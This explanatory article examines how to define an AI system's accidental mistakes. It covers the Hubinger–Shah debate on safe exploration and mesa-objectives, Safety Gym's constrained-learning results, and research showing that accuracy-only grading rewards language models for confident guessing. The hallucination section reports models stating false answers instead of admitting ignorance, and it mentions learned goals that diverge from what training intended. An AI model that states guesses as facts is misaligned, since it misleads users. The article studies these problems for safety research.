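# What counts as an accidental mistake by an AI system

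## The dispute and the four definitions

An accidental mistake by an AI system is, in the plainest sense, harm that the system causes and nobody wanted. AI safety researchers call such harm an accident to distinguish it from misuse, where a person uses the system to cause harm on purpose. But this definition doesn't specify how to judge whether the harm was wanted. Engineers build a learning system for some purpose, and the trained system may have picked up an aim of its own that need not match it. The formula that scored the system's behaviour in training also assigns a number to every outcome, regardless of what anyone intended. If the system smashes a vase, that can therefore be an accident by one of these standards but not by another.

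Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, two researchers in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want), disagreed about the standard in the winter of 2019–20. Hubinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group in California. Shah published a long review of the alignment field that winter. They were discussing safe exploration, the established machine learning problem of how a system can try new actions while it learns without causing serious harm.

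### The definition of 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) had already defined "accident" as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge from a machine-learning system when its builders specify the wrong objective, are not careful enough about the learning process, or make other implementation errors. The paper also described an accident more loosely as a case where a human designer had a certain task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built for that task produced harmful and unexpected results.

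Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by where the process went wrong, and illustrated them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. First, the designer may write down an objective that leads to harm even if the robot learns it perfectly. For example, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its own vision. Second, the designer may be able to judge the robot's behaviour correctly but find it impractical to do so often, so the robot has to guess which stray objects are rubbish and which belong to someone. Third, the objective may be right, but the accident may result from poor training data or from the learning itself. This category includes problems of safe exploration, such as a robot that experiments with ways of mopping and puts a wet mop into an electrical outlet.

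The definition depends only on the designer's intentions, not on whether the robot could have intentions or whether a failure might also go against them. Hubinger's question arises only once a trained system might have an aim of its own, and explaining how that could happen requires some vocabulary.

### How a household robot learns

A robot might have the job of carrying dirty cups from the living room to the kitchen sink. Its *policy* is the rule that turns camera and sensor readings into its next movement. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, a very large formula with adjustable numbers, and researchers also call the trained network the *model*. A *reward* is a number that measures how well the robot is doing during training. For example, the robot might get 1 for each cup that reaches the sink and lose 5 for each cup it breaks. The rule that assigns these numbers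 is the *reward function*, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to increase the reward. A *loss function* also measures performance, but a higher loss is worse, so training aims to reduce it.

Training proceeds in *episodes*. An episode might be one evening, starting when the robot enters a littered room and ending when a timer stops it and the engineers put everything back. The history of an episode, h, is everything the robot sensed and did, and how the evening ended. R(h) is the total reward for that history. An evening with two cups in the sink and one broken gives R(h) = 2 − 5 = −3.

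The *training distribution*, D, is the range of rooms in which the robot practises, together with how often each kind comes up. Perhaps they are all well lit, with low tables and no pets. Training then looks for the policy that makes this quantity as large as possible:

average of R(h), over rooms drawn from D

The formula is an average over the rooms in D, so a policy can score well and still fail occasionally. It does not cover rooms outside D. R includes only what the engineers thought to put in. The cup robot's reward function has no term for vases, so breaking one does not lower its reward. Amodei and colleagues make the same point with a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room and will probably knock over a vase of water in its path.

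The *base objective* is the objective that training scores, in this case R. Training keeps whatever adjustments raise the score in the practice rooms. It does not write R into the network, and more than one inner aim could produce the same score there. If every sink in those rooms was stainless steel, a robot that aims to get cups into sinks and a robot that aims to get cups onto steel surfaces would behave identically all through training. In a kitchen with a china sink and a steel hob, the first would put cups in the sink and the second would put them on the hob. An objective that the trained model itself pursues is its *mesa-objective* ("mesa" was coined from the Greek for "inside", as a counterpart to "meta"), and a model that has one and searches for ways to achieve it is a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger is closely associated with this idea. His 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP was entirely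 about learned models that themselves optimise for something, and what would follow if their goals differed from the goals used to select them.

Not every model has a mesa-objective. The cup robot's network could just as well be a large set of reflexes that together happen to put cups in the sink, with nothing inside it that could reasonably be called an aim.

### The exchange between Hubinger and Shah

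Hubinger began the dispute with a post called "Safe exploration and corrigibility", in which he discussed a training method from *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019). DeepMind published that work on 13 December 2019, and Hubinger's follow-up post appeared on 6 January 2020, so his first post appeared between those dates.

He was concerned there with how exploration had changed. A learning system has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict, or it will never find better ones. Older methods do this by an explicit rule. Under "epsilon-greedy" exploration, the system usually takes the action it currently rates best, but with some small probability, epsilon, it takes a random one. Hubinger argued that if the policy is safe without the random actions, one need only make sure that the surroundings are safe on average, which is ordinary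 engineering. Newer methods add a term to the loss that favours varied behaviour, and the network learns how to explore. A single policy then both explores and does the job, so the safety of the two can no longer be handled separately.

He also worried that a system with a goal has reason to look for information that helps it reach that goal, but not for information that would show the goal is wrong. The steel-seeking robot would learn its way around a larger kitchen, but it would not run a test to find out whether people wanted their cups on the hob. He connected this worry to corrigibility, an AI system's readiness to let people correct it.

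Shah replied in a comment that "safe exploration" in machine learning normally means that the agent makes no mistakes, even by accident. Epsilon-greedy exploration is not safe in that sense, since a random action can lead the agent into a trap. He supposed that Hubinger instead meant an agent whose exploration does not deceive or hurt people. The two problems seemed almost unrelated to him, and he thought they should not share a name. Hubinger conceded that he was not using the term in its usual sense and said he had no strong feelings about the label.

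Shah's account of the usage was fair, if a little strict. Leike and Reddy describe safe exploration as the problem of training agents where unsafe states exist, and their examples are a mobile robot in a ditch and an embarrassing email to one's boss. The 2016 wording from Amodei and colleagues is less strict. They wanted exploratory actions not to have bad or irrecoverable consequences that *outweigh* the long-term value of exploring, which would permit a small mishap if the robot learned enough from it.

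In his second post, "Exploring safe exploration", Hubinger asked from whose perspective an "accidental mistake" is an accident. For an engineer outside the system, he wrote, every unintended failure is an accident. But that includes most of what people worry about in AI safety, and he was sure the phrase was meant to cover something narrower. He then tried the perspective of the model, followed by that of the loss function. Neither gave him a satisfactory account of safe exploration, so he proposed his own definition, in terms of exploration that gathers data for later training episodes.

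The post originally presented Shah as arguing that safe exploration is "best" defined as the avoidance of accidental mistakes. Shah objected that he had been describing how machine learning researchers currently define the term, and arguing that alignment researchers should not give an established term a second meaning. Hubinger then replaced "best" with "currently".

That settled the misattribution, but Shah and Hubinger still disagreed. Shah agreed that the usual definition makes little sense for very powerful AI systems, because it relies on an engineer outside the system to do the evaluating. But he thought it made a lot of sense for the systems of the day. People who train a self-driving car want it to learn without a single collision, and they can use their knowledge of what a collision is to guide the training. Shah understood "accidental mistake" in exactly the way that Hubinger had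 ruled out at the start of his post, which explains much of their disagreement. He asked Hubinger for a situation that would count as bad exploration under the new definition but not as an accidental mistake, or the other way round. Hubinger could not supply one, because he doubted that "accidental mistake" was a meaningful concept, or at least thought that it had many possible, conflicting definitions.

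MIRI's *February 2020 Newsletter* (2020) recommended the second post as a clarification of the first. It warned that the issues were subtler than they might appear, because people tend to conflate the concepts Hubinger distinguishes.

### What each definition requires

Let h now be the history of an episode that ended in harm. Whether h was an accident depends on who evaluates it, what standard they use, and whether that standard is an intention that existed before the outcome or a verdict on the outcome afterwards.

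Under the *engineer's definition*, a failure is an accident if the people who built or ran the system did not intend it. If I is the set of outcomes that these people intended before the system acted, then:

h is an accident if h is not in I

Under this type of definition, a mistake is accidental if it was unintended, even if an engineer expected that kind of failure. The 2016 definition is of this type and also lists causes.

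Under the *model's definition*, a failure is an accident if the model did not intend it, or would not endorse it in retrospect by its own goals. Let J be the set of outcomes that the model intended, U its mesa-objective, and c the level below which an outcome counts as bad by that objective:

h is an accident if h is not in J, or if U(h) < c

The first half concerns the model's plan before the event, and the second concerns its evaluation of the outcome. The two usually agree, but not always. For example, a robot might clumsily drop a cup and put out a smouldering cigarette with the contents. As Hubinger pointed out, the definition only makes sense for a highly coherent mesa-optimizer, a model with some actual notion of intent. A model that only has reflexes has neither J nor U. He still found this the most sensible reading of "accidental mistake", but argued that such accidents are a problem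 of capability and hardly one of safety.

Under the *loss definition*, a failure is an accident if the loss or reward function used in training would score it badly in retrospect. With d as the level below which a reward counts as bad:

h is an accident if R(h) < d

Hubinger wrote figuratively of a loss function that would not "endorse" a failure. To apply the definition, someone takes the record of what happened and scores it with the function used in training. The score doesn't depend on what the engineer or the model intended, so the definition works for a system that only has reflexes as well as for a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger spoke of a "very low reward" without saying how low, so choosing d takes judgement. If the engineers trained the system under fixed limits as well as a reward (a maximum number of breakages, for example), he would generally count those limits as part of the base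 objective, so R has to include them.

The *generalisation view* is the claim that accidents, under the loss definition, are failures to carry good training behaviour over to new situations. It adds no new evaluator. Hubinger derived it from the loss definition, as a reason to be dissatisfied with that definition. Suppose the cup robot does well in its practice rooms and then breaks cups in a dark room with a dog in it. Its behaviour has failed to generalise, and the evening also scores badly because each broken cup lowers the score by 5. So every generalisation failure, measured by the training score, is an accident under the loss definition. Hubinger concluded from this that safe exploration would simply be the problem of generalisation.

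His conclusion also needs the converse, that every accident under the loss definition is a generalisation failure, and this holds only on a further assumption. Training must already have worked, so that the robot reliably scores well in situations drawn from D:

if R(h) ≥ d whenever the room comes from D, then R(h) < d means that the room came from outside D

Neither a half-trained robot nor a fully trained one that performs well on average but occasionally does badly in a familiar room meets the condition. The loss definition and the generalisation view can give different answers about such failures, so one has to ask their questions separately.

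| Definition | Who evaluates, and by what standard | Before or after the outcome | Questions to put to a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer's definition | The people who built or ran the system, by what they intended | Before | Did any of these people intend this result? |
| Model's definition | The model, by its own goals | Before (intention) or after (endorsement) | Does the model have goals of its own? If so, did it intend this result, and would it endorse the result in retrospect? |
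| Loss definition | Anyone who can apply the training score, by the loss or reward function | After | What score would the function used in training give to this behaviour, and is that score bad? |
| Generalisation view | As under the loss definition, with the system's record in training for comparison | After | Does the behaviour score badly? Had the system already learned to behave well in training? In what way did the new situation differ from those in training? |

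## A robot that collides while it is learning

Engineers who train a robot by trial and error expect it to bump into things before it learns not to. Its collisions are a good first case for the four definitions because the system is simple and researchers have a standard way of counting the failures. Hubinger and Shah both used the example of Safety Gym, a set of simulated tests that OpenAI released on 21 November 2019, shortly before their exchange. OpenAI's announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), described the aim as learning methods that are safe even during training, and gave the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any.

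In each test, a simulated robot crosses a cluttered floor to reach a goal, press a button or push a box. The robot is Point, which can only turn and move on a flat plane; Car, which has two powered wheels; or Doggo, which walks on four legs. The clutter includes danger zones on the floor, fragile vases, fixed pillars, buttons the robot should not press, and moving objects called gremlins. The simulator rearranges everything at the start of each episode, so the robot can't succeed by memorising a route.

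### Reward and cost

The paper that accompanied the release set out the mathematics. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, kept two scores apart. The reward covers only the task, such as moving towards the goal and reaching it. The cost covers only safety: it is 1 for every time step in which the robot does something unsafe, whichever kind of object is involved, and 0 for every other step. If R(h) is the total reward in an episode and C(h) the total cost, training looks for the policy that solves this problem:

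maximise the average of R(h), while the average of C(h) ≤ b

Here b is the cost limit, which the engineers choose. Mathematicians call this setup a constrained Markov decision process, and the cost limit is the constraint. A Markov decision process is the standard description of an agent that acts step by step, where the chances of what happens next depend only on the present state and action.

Subtracting a penalty for each collision from the reward would be simpler, but OpenAI illustrated the problem with this using a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. Suppose a trip pays 10 and the fine is 4. If reckless driving allows two extra trips but causes three collisions, the car gains 20 and loses 12, so training will favour recklessness. The engineers could raise the fine, but they can't tell beforehand which fine will produce the safety they want.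 The car will drive dangerously if the fine is too low and may learn nothing if it is too high. With a constraint, they choose the acceptable collision rate instead, and the training process adjusts the fine until the car meets it. *Lagrangian* methods do this by training the policy on R(h) − λ × C(h), where the fine λ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below.

### Counting over the whole of training

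A policy that meets the limit when training ends may have broken it thousands of times during training. Ray and colleagues therefore recommended a measure that covers all of the agent's experience rather than separate test episodes. This measure, the *cost rate*, is the sum of all costs since training began divided by the number of steps. They chose it mainly because it corresponds directly to safety outcomes, with a lower cost rate meaning fewer unsafe events. It also allows comparisons between training runs of different lengths, though they acknowledged that a very long run could average out high costs at the start. A run whose cost varies widely can also have the same cost rate as a steady one, although engineers would prefer the steady one.

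The cost rate makes the engineer's definition measurable. It counts an unsafe step even if the engineers foresaw that such steps would occur. It also counts unsafe steps when the total is below the limit, because Ray and colleagues chose to include all costs and not only the excess. They set the limit at 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode and trained the Point and Car robots for 10 million steps. A run that stayed exactly at the limit throughout would contain 250,000 unsafe steps. The engineers would have tolerated these steps in advance without wanting them, and a measure of only the excess would count none of them.

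The measurement can still miss things that the definition would include, because the cost function contains only what somebody put into it. In the easier version of the goal task, for example, the robot can knock over a vase without penalty. The designers chose this deliberately, but in a real kitchen the same gap could be an oversight. Ray and colleagues addressed the objection that engineers can get a cost function wrong just as they can a reward function, so constraints may only move the problem. They replied that people could teach the cost function by example, as they already do with reward functions. They also conjectured that a rule such as "do not physically strike a human" would carry over between tasks more easily than a reward for assembling a particular widget, but Safety Gym did not test this.

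### The results of 2019

The researchers compared five learning methods. PPO and TRPO are standard methods that improve a policy in small steps, and here they received no information about cost. The researchers also tested a Lagrangian version of each. The fifth method, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), recalculates its penalty at every update. The table gives averages over all 18 environments with unsafe objects, as percentages of plain PPO's figures.

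| Method | Reward at the end | Cost above the limit at the end | Cost rate over all training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 109.4% | 113.2% | 100.4% |
| CPO | 78.4% | 59.3% | 64.6% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 33.1% | 1.8% | 26.5% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 24.0% | 2.6% | 24.5% |

The Lagrangian methods came close to meeting the cost limit by the end, but they lost two thirds or more of the reward. CPO kept most of the reward but went over the limit in almost every environment. This surprised the researchers, because the work that introduced CPO in 2017 had found the opposite. The four-legged robot did worst. Without a cost limit it learned to walk and scored well, but with the limit PPO-Lagrangian earned 0% of plain PPO's reward and TRPO-Lagrangian about 5%. Because the robot hardly did the task in those runs, its low cost is poor evidence that it walked safely.

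These figures come from three runs per environment with hand-tuned settings, and the researchers warned against reading them as the best each method could do. Their more lasting observation was that unsafe behavior stayed common during training because standard methods, which have neither a memory of past experience nor a model of their surroundings, have to keep running into danger to keep learning about it.

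### What benchmarks measure now

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) at Peking University built *Safety-Gymnasium*, a successor to Safety Gym. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) uses it for its experiments and describes it as keeping Safety Gym's original purpose, which is to test whether an agent can learn its task without sacrificing safety during training. However, according to *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024), a number of benchmark comparisons look only at the reward and cost of the final policy.

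Papers from 2026 differ in how they report violations. *CAPSULE* (2026) reports violations in ten evaluation episodes after each training update, which leaves out those that happen during the training itself. *CSPO* (2026) reports the share of training epochs (rounds of data-gathering) in which the average cost was over the limit, but only after the first 30% of training. That suits a study of how steadily a method keeps to the limit once it has found it, but it leaves out the period in which a system that is still learning is likely to do the most damage.

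Two other works from 2026 do cover the whole of training. *CRAX* (2026) reports the average amount by which a method exceeded its cost limit while learning. On one task, Humanoid Velocity, every method but one went over the limit during training, but all were within it at the end. A table of final results would not have shown which method had learned safely. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard, requiring the policy to meet the cost limit in every training episode. They recorded the largest cost at any point in training and tested their method on a real remote-controlled race car that had to get past three tyres. Over five repetitions, the car ended up earning roughly twice the reward of its cautious starting policy, and its measured cost stayed within the limit throughout.

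### One hundred collisions

Suppose that engineers train a robot for 10,000 episodes of 100 steps each, a million steps in all. They use epsilon-greedy exploration, so a rule outside the policy replaces 5% of the robot's actions with random ones. One in 500 of these random actions makes the robot hit a hazard, while the actions the policy chooses never do.

1,000,000 × 0.05 = 50,000 random actions

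50,000 ÷ 500 = 100 collisions

After training, the engineers switch off the random actions and the robot never collides again, so an evaluation of the final policy finds no collisions. The cost rate is 100 collisions divided by a million steps, or 0.0001 per step. If the engineers had allowed an average of one collision in every 50 episodes, the average overshoot would also be about zero, because the robot collided only once in every 100 episodes. Two of the three measures would then give a perfect result despite the 100 collisions.

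By the engineer's definition, all 100 collisions are accidents. The engineers wrote the exploration rule and could easily have calculated the total, but they wanted the information from random actions, not the crashes. If they had steered the robot into a wall on purpose to record sensor data from a crash, that collision would not be an accident, because they intended it.

The model's definition compares an outcome with what the model was aiming at, which isn't useful in this case. The outside rule chose every action that led to a collision, while the policy preferred some other action each time. Even if the policy had clearly intended to reach the goal, that intention would have played no part in these collisions. Under this definition, the crash would strictly still count as an accident, since the robot did not intend it, but the engineers would learn nothing about the robot from that.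 Shah also pointed out that the policies in Safety Gym aren't mesa-optimizers, so they have no intentions to compare with the outcome.

Under the loss definition, whether the collision is an accident depends on what the training score includes. Suppose the robot gains 1 point for each goal it reaches and loses 5 for each collision. An episode with three goals and one collision scores 3 − 5 = −2, so the collision is an accident if any score below zero counts as bad. If the reward covers only the task, as in Safety Gym, the same episode scores 3 and looks like a success, unless the cost limit counts as part of the score.

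The generalisation view doesn't cover these collisions, because they happened in the rooms where the robot was practising and would have happened however well its policy carried over to new rooms. So the loss definition and the generalisation view can differ in this case.

### Exploration within an episode and across episodes

Hubinger's own definition of safe exploration depends on a distinction that Shah had introduced in his comments on the first post.

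*Within-episode exploration* is information-gathering that improves performance before the episode ends. A robot does this when it enters an unfamiliar room and looks around for the goal. Shah's example was OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. Its training varied the strength of a monster called Roshan from game to game, so the system learned to check how strong Roshan was in the current one. Ordinary training reinforces this behaviour without a special incentive, because a policy that looks first scores better in the same episode.

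*Across-episode exploration*, such as the 50,000 random actions, improves only later episodes. A random turn to the left usually wastes a little time in the current episode, but the learning algorithm can use the record of it to improve the policy. Because training scores each episode separately, it doesn't reward the policy for exploring to improve later episodes, so engineers have to build this exploration in. Hubinger allowed for an exception, in which a model that knew it was in training might explore for the sake of its own future versions. Shah inferred that if a procedure designed by people decides where to explore, any goals the model may have don't affect the exploration.

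Exploring by looking around the room helps the robot earn more reward this evening, while exploring through random actions tends to make it earn less, sometimes much less. Hubinger proposed that safe exploration means making across-episode exploration less harmful to the reward the system is supposed to be earning. He thought this mattered most for systems that learn in the real world, where collecting more data about car crashes may mean crashing a car.

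The engineers of the 100-collision robot could cut its share of random actions from 5% to 1%. They could then expect 20 collisions, but the robot would try only 10,000 random actions and learn correspondingly less. Or they could add a *safety filter*, which blocks actions it predicts to be dangerous. A filter that stopped nine in ten of the dangerous actions and no harmless ones would leave 10 collisions and 49,910 random actions to learn from. Hubinger's definition explains why the filter is better safe-exploration work, which a count of collisions alone does not. The experiments in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* suggest that such a gain is realistic. Even approximate filters could sharply reduce violations during training, and the resulting policies performed at least as well as those from ordinary constrained methods.

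The race car's method, called SOOPER, works similarly. Before each action, the program adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the car takes the action and then follows a cautious policy. If the sum reaches the limit, the cautious policy takes over. The car tries bolder actions in a simulation learned from its own driving, where it gets a bonus for actions whose results the simulation can't yet predict. Wendl and colleagues proved that this keeps every training episode within the limit with high probability. The proof assumes that the cautious policy is safe from the start, so someone has to supply a fair amount of knowledge about danger before learning begins.

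That assumption supports Shah's remark that the field's methods rely on the engineer's knowledge. Shah asked Hubinger for an algorithm that improved across-episode exploration from the agent's point of view rather than the engineer's, and said he knew of none, in Safety Gym or elsewhere. Hubinger answered that he had never meant the agent's point of view, and that by "reward" he meant the actual reward function used in training.

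Shah wanted an example that separates better across-episode exploration from the prevention of accidental mistakes, and Hubinger never gave him one. Such examples are easy to find once the engineer's definition is fixed. If the robot makes all its 50,000 random moves on an empty stretch of floor, it loses time in every episode and learns almost nothing, so its across-episode exploration is poor, but it hits nothing and there is no accident. If a wheel slips after training, when the random actions are off, and the robot hits a pillar, that is an accident by the engineer's definition even though the robot wasn't exploring.

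So the concepts do differ, and Hubinger could have met the challenge by picking a definition. Shah's practical point still holds, because the methods in Safety Gym aim to reduce unwanted collisions during training, which fits both descriptions. Hubinger's description is more useful for problems that the field had not taken up. One such problem is whether exploration produces data that would correct a wrong goal or only data that makes the system better at pursuing it, and a robot could gather either kind without hitting anything.

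Alex Ray, who had worked on Safety Gym, doubted that the distinction between the two kinds of exploration would last. People learn without episodes, and he expected AI systems eventually to do the same, at which point the two kinds would merge. Hubinger agreed that he had perhaps overemphasized the distinction, but he still wanted to separate exploration that is rewarded in training from exploration that isn't, with or without episodes. Learning from one continuous run, without resets, is still an open problem in safe-exploration research, according to Wendl and colleagues.

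### Whether the cost limit belongs to the objective

Hubinger counts constraints as part of the base objective, so he also questioned whether they have much to do with exploration. On this view, someone who adds a constraint is mostly describing the task better, as they would be if they corrected the reward function.

This is plausible for the finished policy. A robot that reaches its goals and keeps its collisions under a limit is doing what the engineers asked, and it makes little difference whether they wrote the request as one formula or two. But the limit applies to an average over many episodes. If the engineers allow one collision in 50 episodes, the 100-collision robot stays well within its limit throughout training. No single collision breaks a limit on the average, so none is a violation under the loss definition, even though the engineer's definition still counts 100 accidents.

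Using the penalty from a Lagrangian method to score a single collision doesn't help much either, because the penalty changes during training. For the episode with three goals and one collision, the penalty λ might be 0.5 early in training, which gives a score of 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. Later it might be 10, which gives 3 − 10 = −7. With zero as the cutoff, the same crash would count as an accident in the second month of training but not in the first.

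No objective for a single policy can express the whole safety requirement. Wendl and colleagues require the policy in every episode to meet the limit throughout learning. The Humanoid Velocity result shows that a method can meet the limit at the end and still fail this condition. Hubinger conceded that constraints do have a safe-exploration component, in so far as they restrict exploration across episodes. Shah likewise read Safety Gym as two separate proposals, one about how to specify what the robot should do and one about measuring its failures throughout training.

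### Degrees of harm, and regret

Ray had another doubt, which applies to all four definitions. He expected outcomes to range smoothly from wanted to unwanted, with no sharp boundary around accidents. People would ordinarily call it an accident if a robot arm crashed into a table, but not if it moved in a way that wore out its joints sooner, though its owners would like to avoid that too.

The engineer's definition works badly for wear. Nobody intends wear, so strictly every worn joint is an accident. The default cost function in Safety Gym has a related weakness, because it assigns a cost of 1 to an unsafe step whether the robot brushes a vase or charges into it. Suppose that 95 of the 100 collisions are light touches and 5 are heavy crashes, while a second robot has 20 collisions, all heavy. By a simple count, the second robot is five times safer. But if a touch has a cost of 0.1 and a crash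 has a cost of 10, the totals are 59.5 for the first robot and 200 for the second, so the first robot is safer. Safety Gym lets engineers put such weights into the cost function, and the total cost then matters more than which events count as accidents.

One commenter wanted to go further and replace the notion of an accident with *regret*, which is the reward a learner loses compared with the best possible policy, added up over all episodes:

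regret = sum over all episodes of (average reward of the best policy − average reward of the policy in use)

If a catastrophe is possible and bad enough to outweigh every other loss, a learner can keep its regret low only by avoiding the catastrophe while still finding out what it needs to know. Safe exploration would then need no separate definition, because it would just be good learning when some mistakes cause very large losses.

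The argument works for catastrophes but is harder to apply to smaller harms. Suppose a cautious robot never collides but learns more slowly than the 100-collision robot, earning one point less per episode for its first 2,000 episodes, or 2,000 points less in total. If the penalty for a collision is 5 points, the robot that collides loses only 500 and has the lower regret. If the penalty is 50, it loses 5,000 and the cautious robot has the lower regret. The order flips at 20 points per collision, so the engineers have to know the right penalty before they can use regret to judge which robot learned better. The same trade-off made the self-driving car's fine hard to set.

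Researchers have adopted regret but still treat safety separately from reward. Ray and colleagues described their cost rate as a measure of "safety regret" and kept it apart from reward. Wendl and colleagues proved that their method's regret, measured in reward alone, grows more slowly than the number of episodes, and they imposed the cost limit as a separate condition on each episode. They accept poor performance from a robot that is still learning, but they don't let better performance make up for a breach of the safety limit.

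## A language model that guesses and is wrong

Under the loss definition, whether a robot's collision was an accident depended on what the engineers had included in the score. This dependence is easier to see in language models, because anyone can score the same false answer under several rules.

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A *hallucination* is a plausible falsehood that such a model states with confidence. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of them at OpenAI, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. The paper traces such errors to the loss function used in the first stage of training and to the way the field grades finished models.

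### False answers from true text

In the first stage, *pretraining*, the model learns to predict an enormous collection of text. Its loss function is:

loss = average of −ln p(x), over texts x drawn from the training distribution

Here p(x) is the probability the model assigned to the text, and ln is the natural logarithm. The loss is low when the model assigned high probability to what people wrote.

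Suppose the questions ask for the birthdays of people whom the model never met in training. When people write about someone like this, they give a date 80% of the time and say that they don't know it the other 20%. The model can learn those proportions, but it can't learn the dates. Its best option is to put 20% of its probability on "I don't know" and spread the other 80% evenly over 365 dates:

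0.2 × −ln(0.2) + 0.8 × −ln(0.8 ÷ 365) ≈ 5.22

A more cautious model might put 99% on "I don't know" and spread only 1% over the dates:

0.2 × −ln(0.99) + 0.8 × −ln(0.01 ÷ 365) ≈ 8.41

Training lowers the loss, so it favours the first model. Although the training text contained no false dates, that model states a wrong date about 79.8% of the time when it samples its answers from its own probabilities, compared with about 1% for the cautious model.

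Kalai and colleagues proved a general version of this by comparing two tasks, producing valid answers and recognising them. For the second task, take a mixture of half valid answers and half random wrong ones, and count an answer as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1 divided by the number of possible wrong answers. Then:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid answers ÷ number of wrong answers) − δ

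In the birthday example there are 364 wrong dates, so the cutoff is about 0.0027. The first model gives each date a probability of only 0.0022, so it rejects them all, including the true one. True dates make up 40% of the mixture, so the misclassification rate is 0.4. With two valid answers (the true date and "I don't know") and δ equal to zero, the formula gives 0.8 − 2/364 ≈ 79.5%, just under the actual error rate.

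The last term, δ, measures *miscalibration*, a mismatch between the model's probabilities and how often things occur in the text. It is the difference between the share of the model's answers that lie above the cutoff and the share of real text that does. The cautious model answers "I don't know" 99% of the time where people write it 20% of the time, so its δ is 0.79, which is large enough that the bound doesn't rule out its low error rate. Pretraining tends to reduce δ, because whenever δ isn't zero, the model can lower its loss by slightly scaling the probabilities above the cutoff up or down. A model that has finished learning should therefore have a small δ.

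The number of errors to expect from a model depends on how many facts are missing from its training text. Researchers can estimate this from the facts that appear there exactly once, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is roughly 20%. Likewise, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. National capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

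The bound does not explain every hallucination. DeepSeek-V3 also miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", though anyone can work out the answer. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to a poor model of the problem, since language models process text in chunks of several letters. The bound also does not make hallucination inevitable. A program with a fixed list of answers and a calculator could say "I don't know" to everything else and never state a falsehood. Developers try to move models in that direction during the second stage, *post-training*, when they adjust the pretrained model with examples, human ratings or rewards.

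### Grading that pays for guesses

A *benchmark* is a standard test that developers use to compare models. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 30% chance of being right therefore earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Guessing scores better on average whenever the chance of being right is above zero, even if it is only 1 in 365, as with a random guess at a birthday. Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine use this kind of grading. The tenth, WildBench, rates replies from 1 to 10, and under its instructions an admission of ignorance could get a lower mark than a fair answer with factual errors.

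Now suppose that a wrong answer costs 3 points. The same guess is worth:

0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = 0.3 − 2.1 = −1.8

Declining still scores 0, so it is now the better choice. In general, with a penalty of L points and a probability p of being right, guessing is better than declining only if p − (1 − p) × L is above zero, which means that p must exceed L ÷ (1 + L).

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed before a guess pays | Average value of a guess at 30% confidence |
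|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0% | 0.3 |
| 1 | above 50% | −0.4 |
| 3 | above 75% | −1.8 |
| 9 | above 90% | −6.0 |

Results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show how much the grading can matter. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, the older model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined 52%. The older model is two points ahead on accuracy, but if each right answer earns a point and each wrong one loses a point, it scores −51 per hundred questions and the newer one scores −4.

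Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested whether judging models by accuracy would lead a developer to reject a technique that reduces false answers. The test appears in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of their paper that *Nature* published in April 2026. The model answered each question twice, compared the answers, and declined to answer if they disagreed. This reduced both errors and accuracy for all four models tested (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5), so a team that looked only at accuracy would have dropped the technique. GPT-5's accuracy, for example, fell from 0.49 to 0.42, while its score with a 1-point penalty for each wrong answer rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

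Kalai and colleagues proposed stating the scoring rule in the question itself. When the rule was stated, the technique improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. Stating the rule also changed some models' behaviour a great deal. GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of questions under the ordinary prompt but only 1.5% when the prompt told it that guessing carried no penalty. But when the stated penalty was 3 or 9, all four of the larger models scored below zero without the technique, so they would have done better to say "I don't know" every time. They were therefore still overconfident even when told the rule, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary users rarely state one.

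This is good evidence about incentives but weaker evidence about causes. The experiment shows that developers who judged techniques by accuracy would choose the wrong one, but it doesn't show how often developers have done so. OpenAI itself says that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. A more direct test is to change the reward in training and see what the model learns.

### Changing the reward in training

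Several papers from 2026 do this. In the experiments of *KARL* (2026), rewards based only on whether an answer was right improved accuracy but eliminated "I don't know" responses, and models trained this way gave many false answers. This result from an actual training run supports the argument about guessing.

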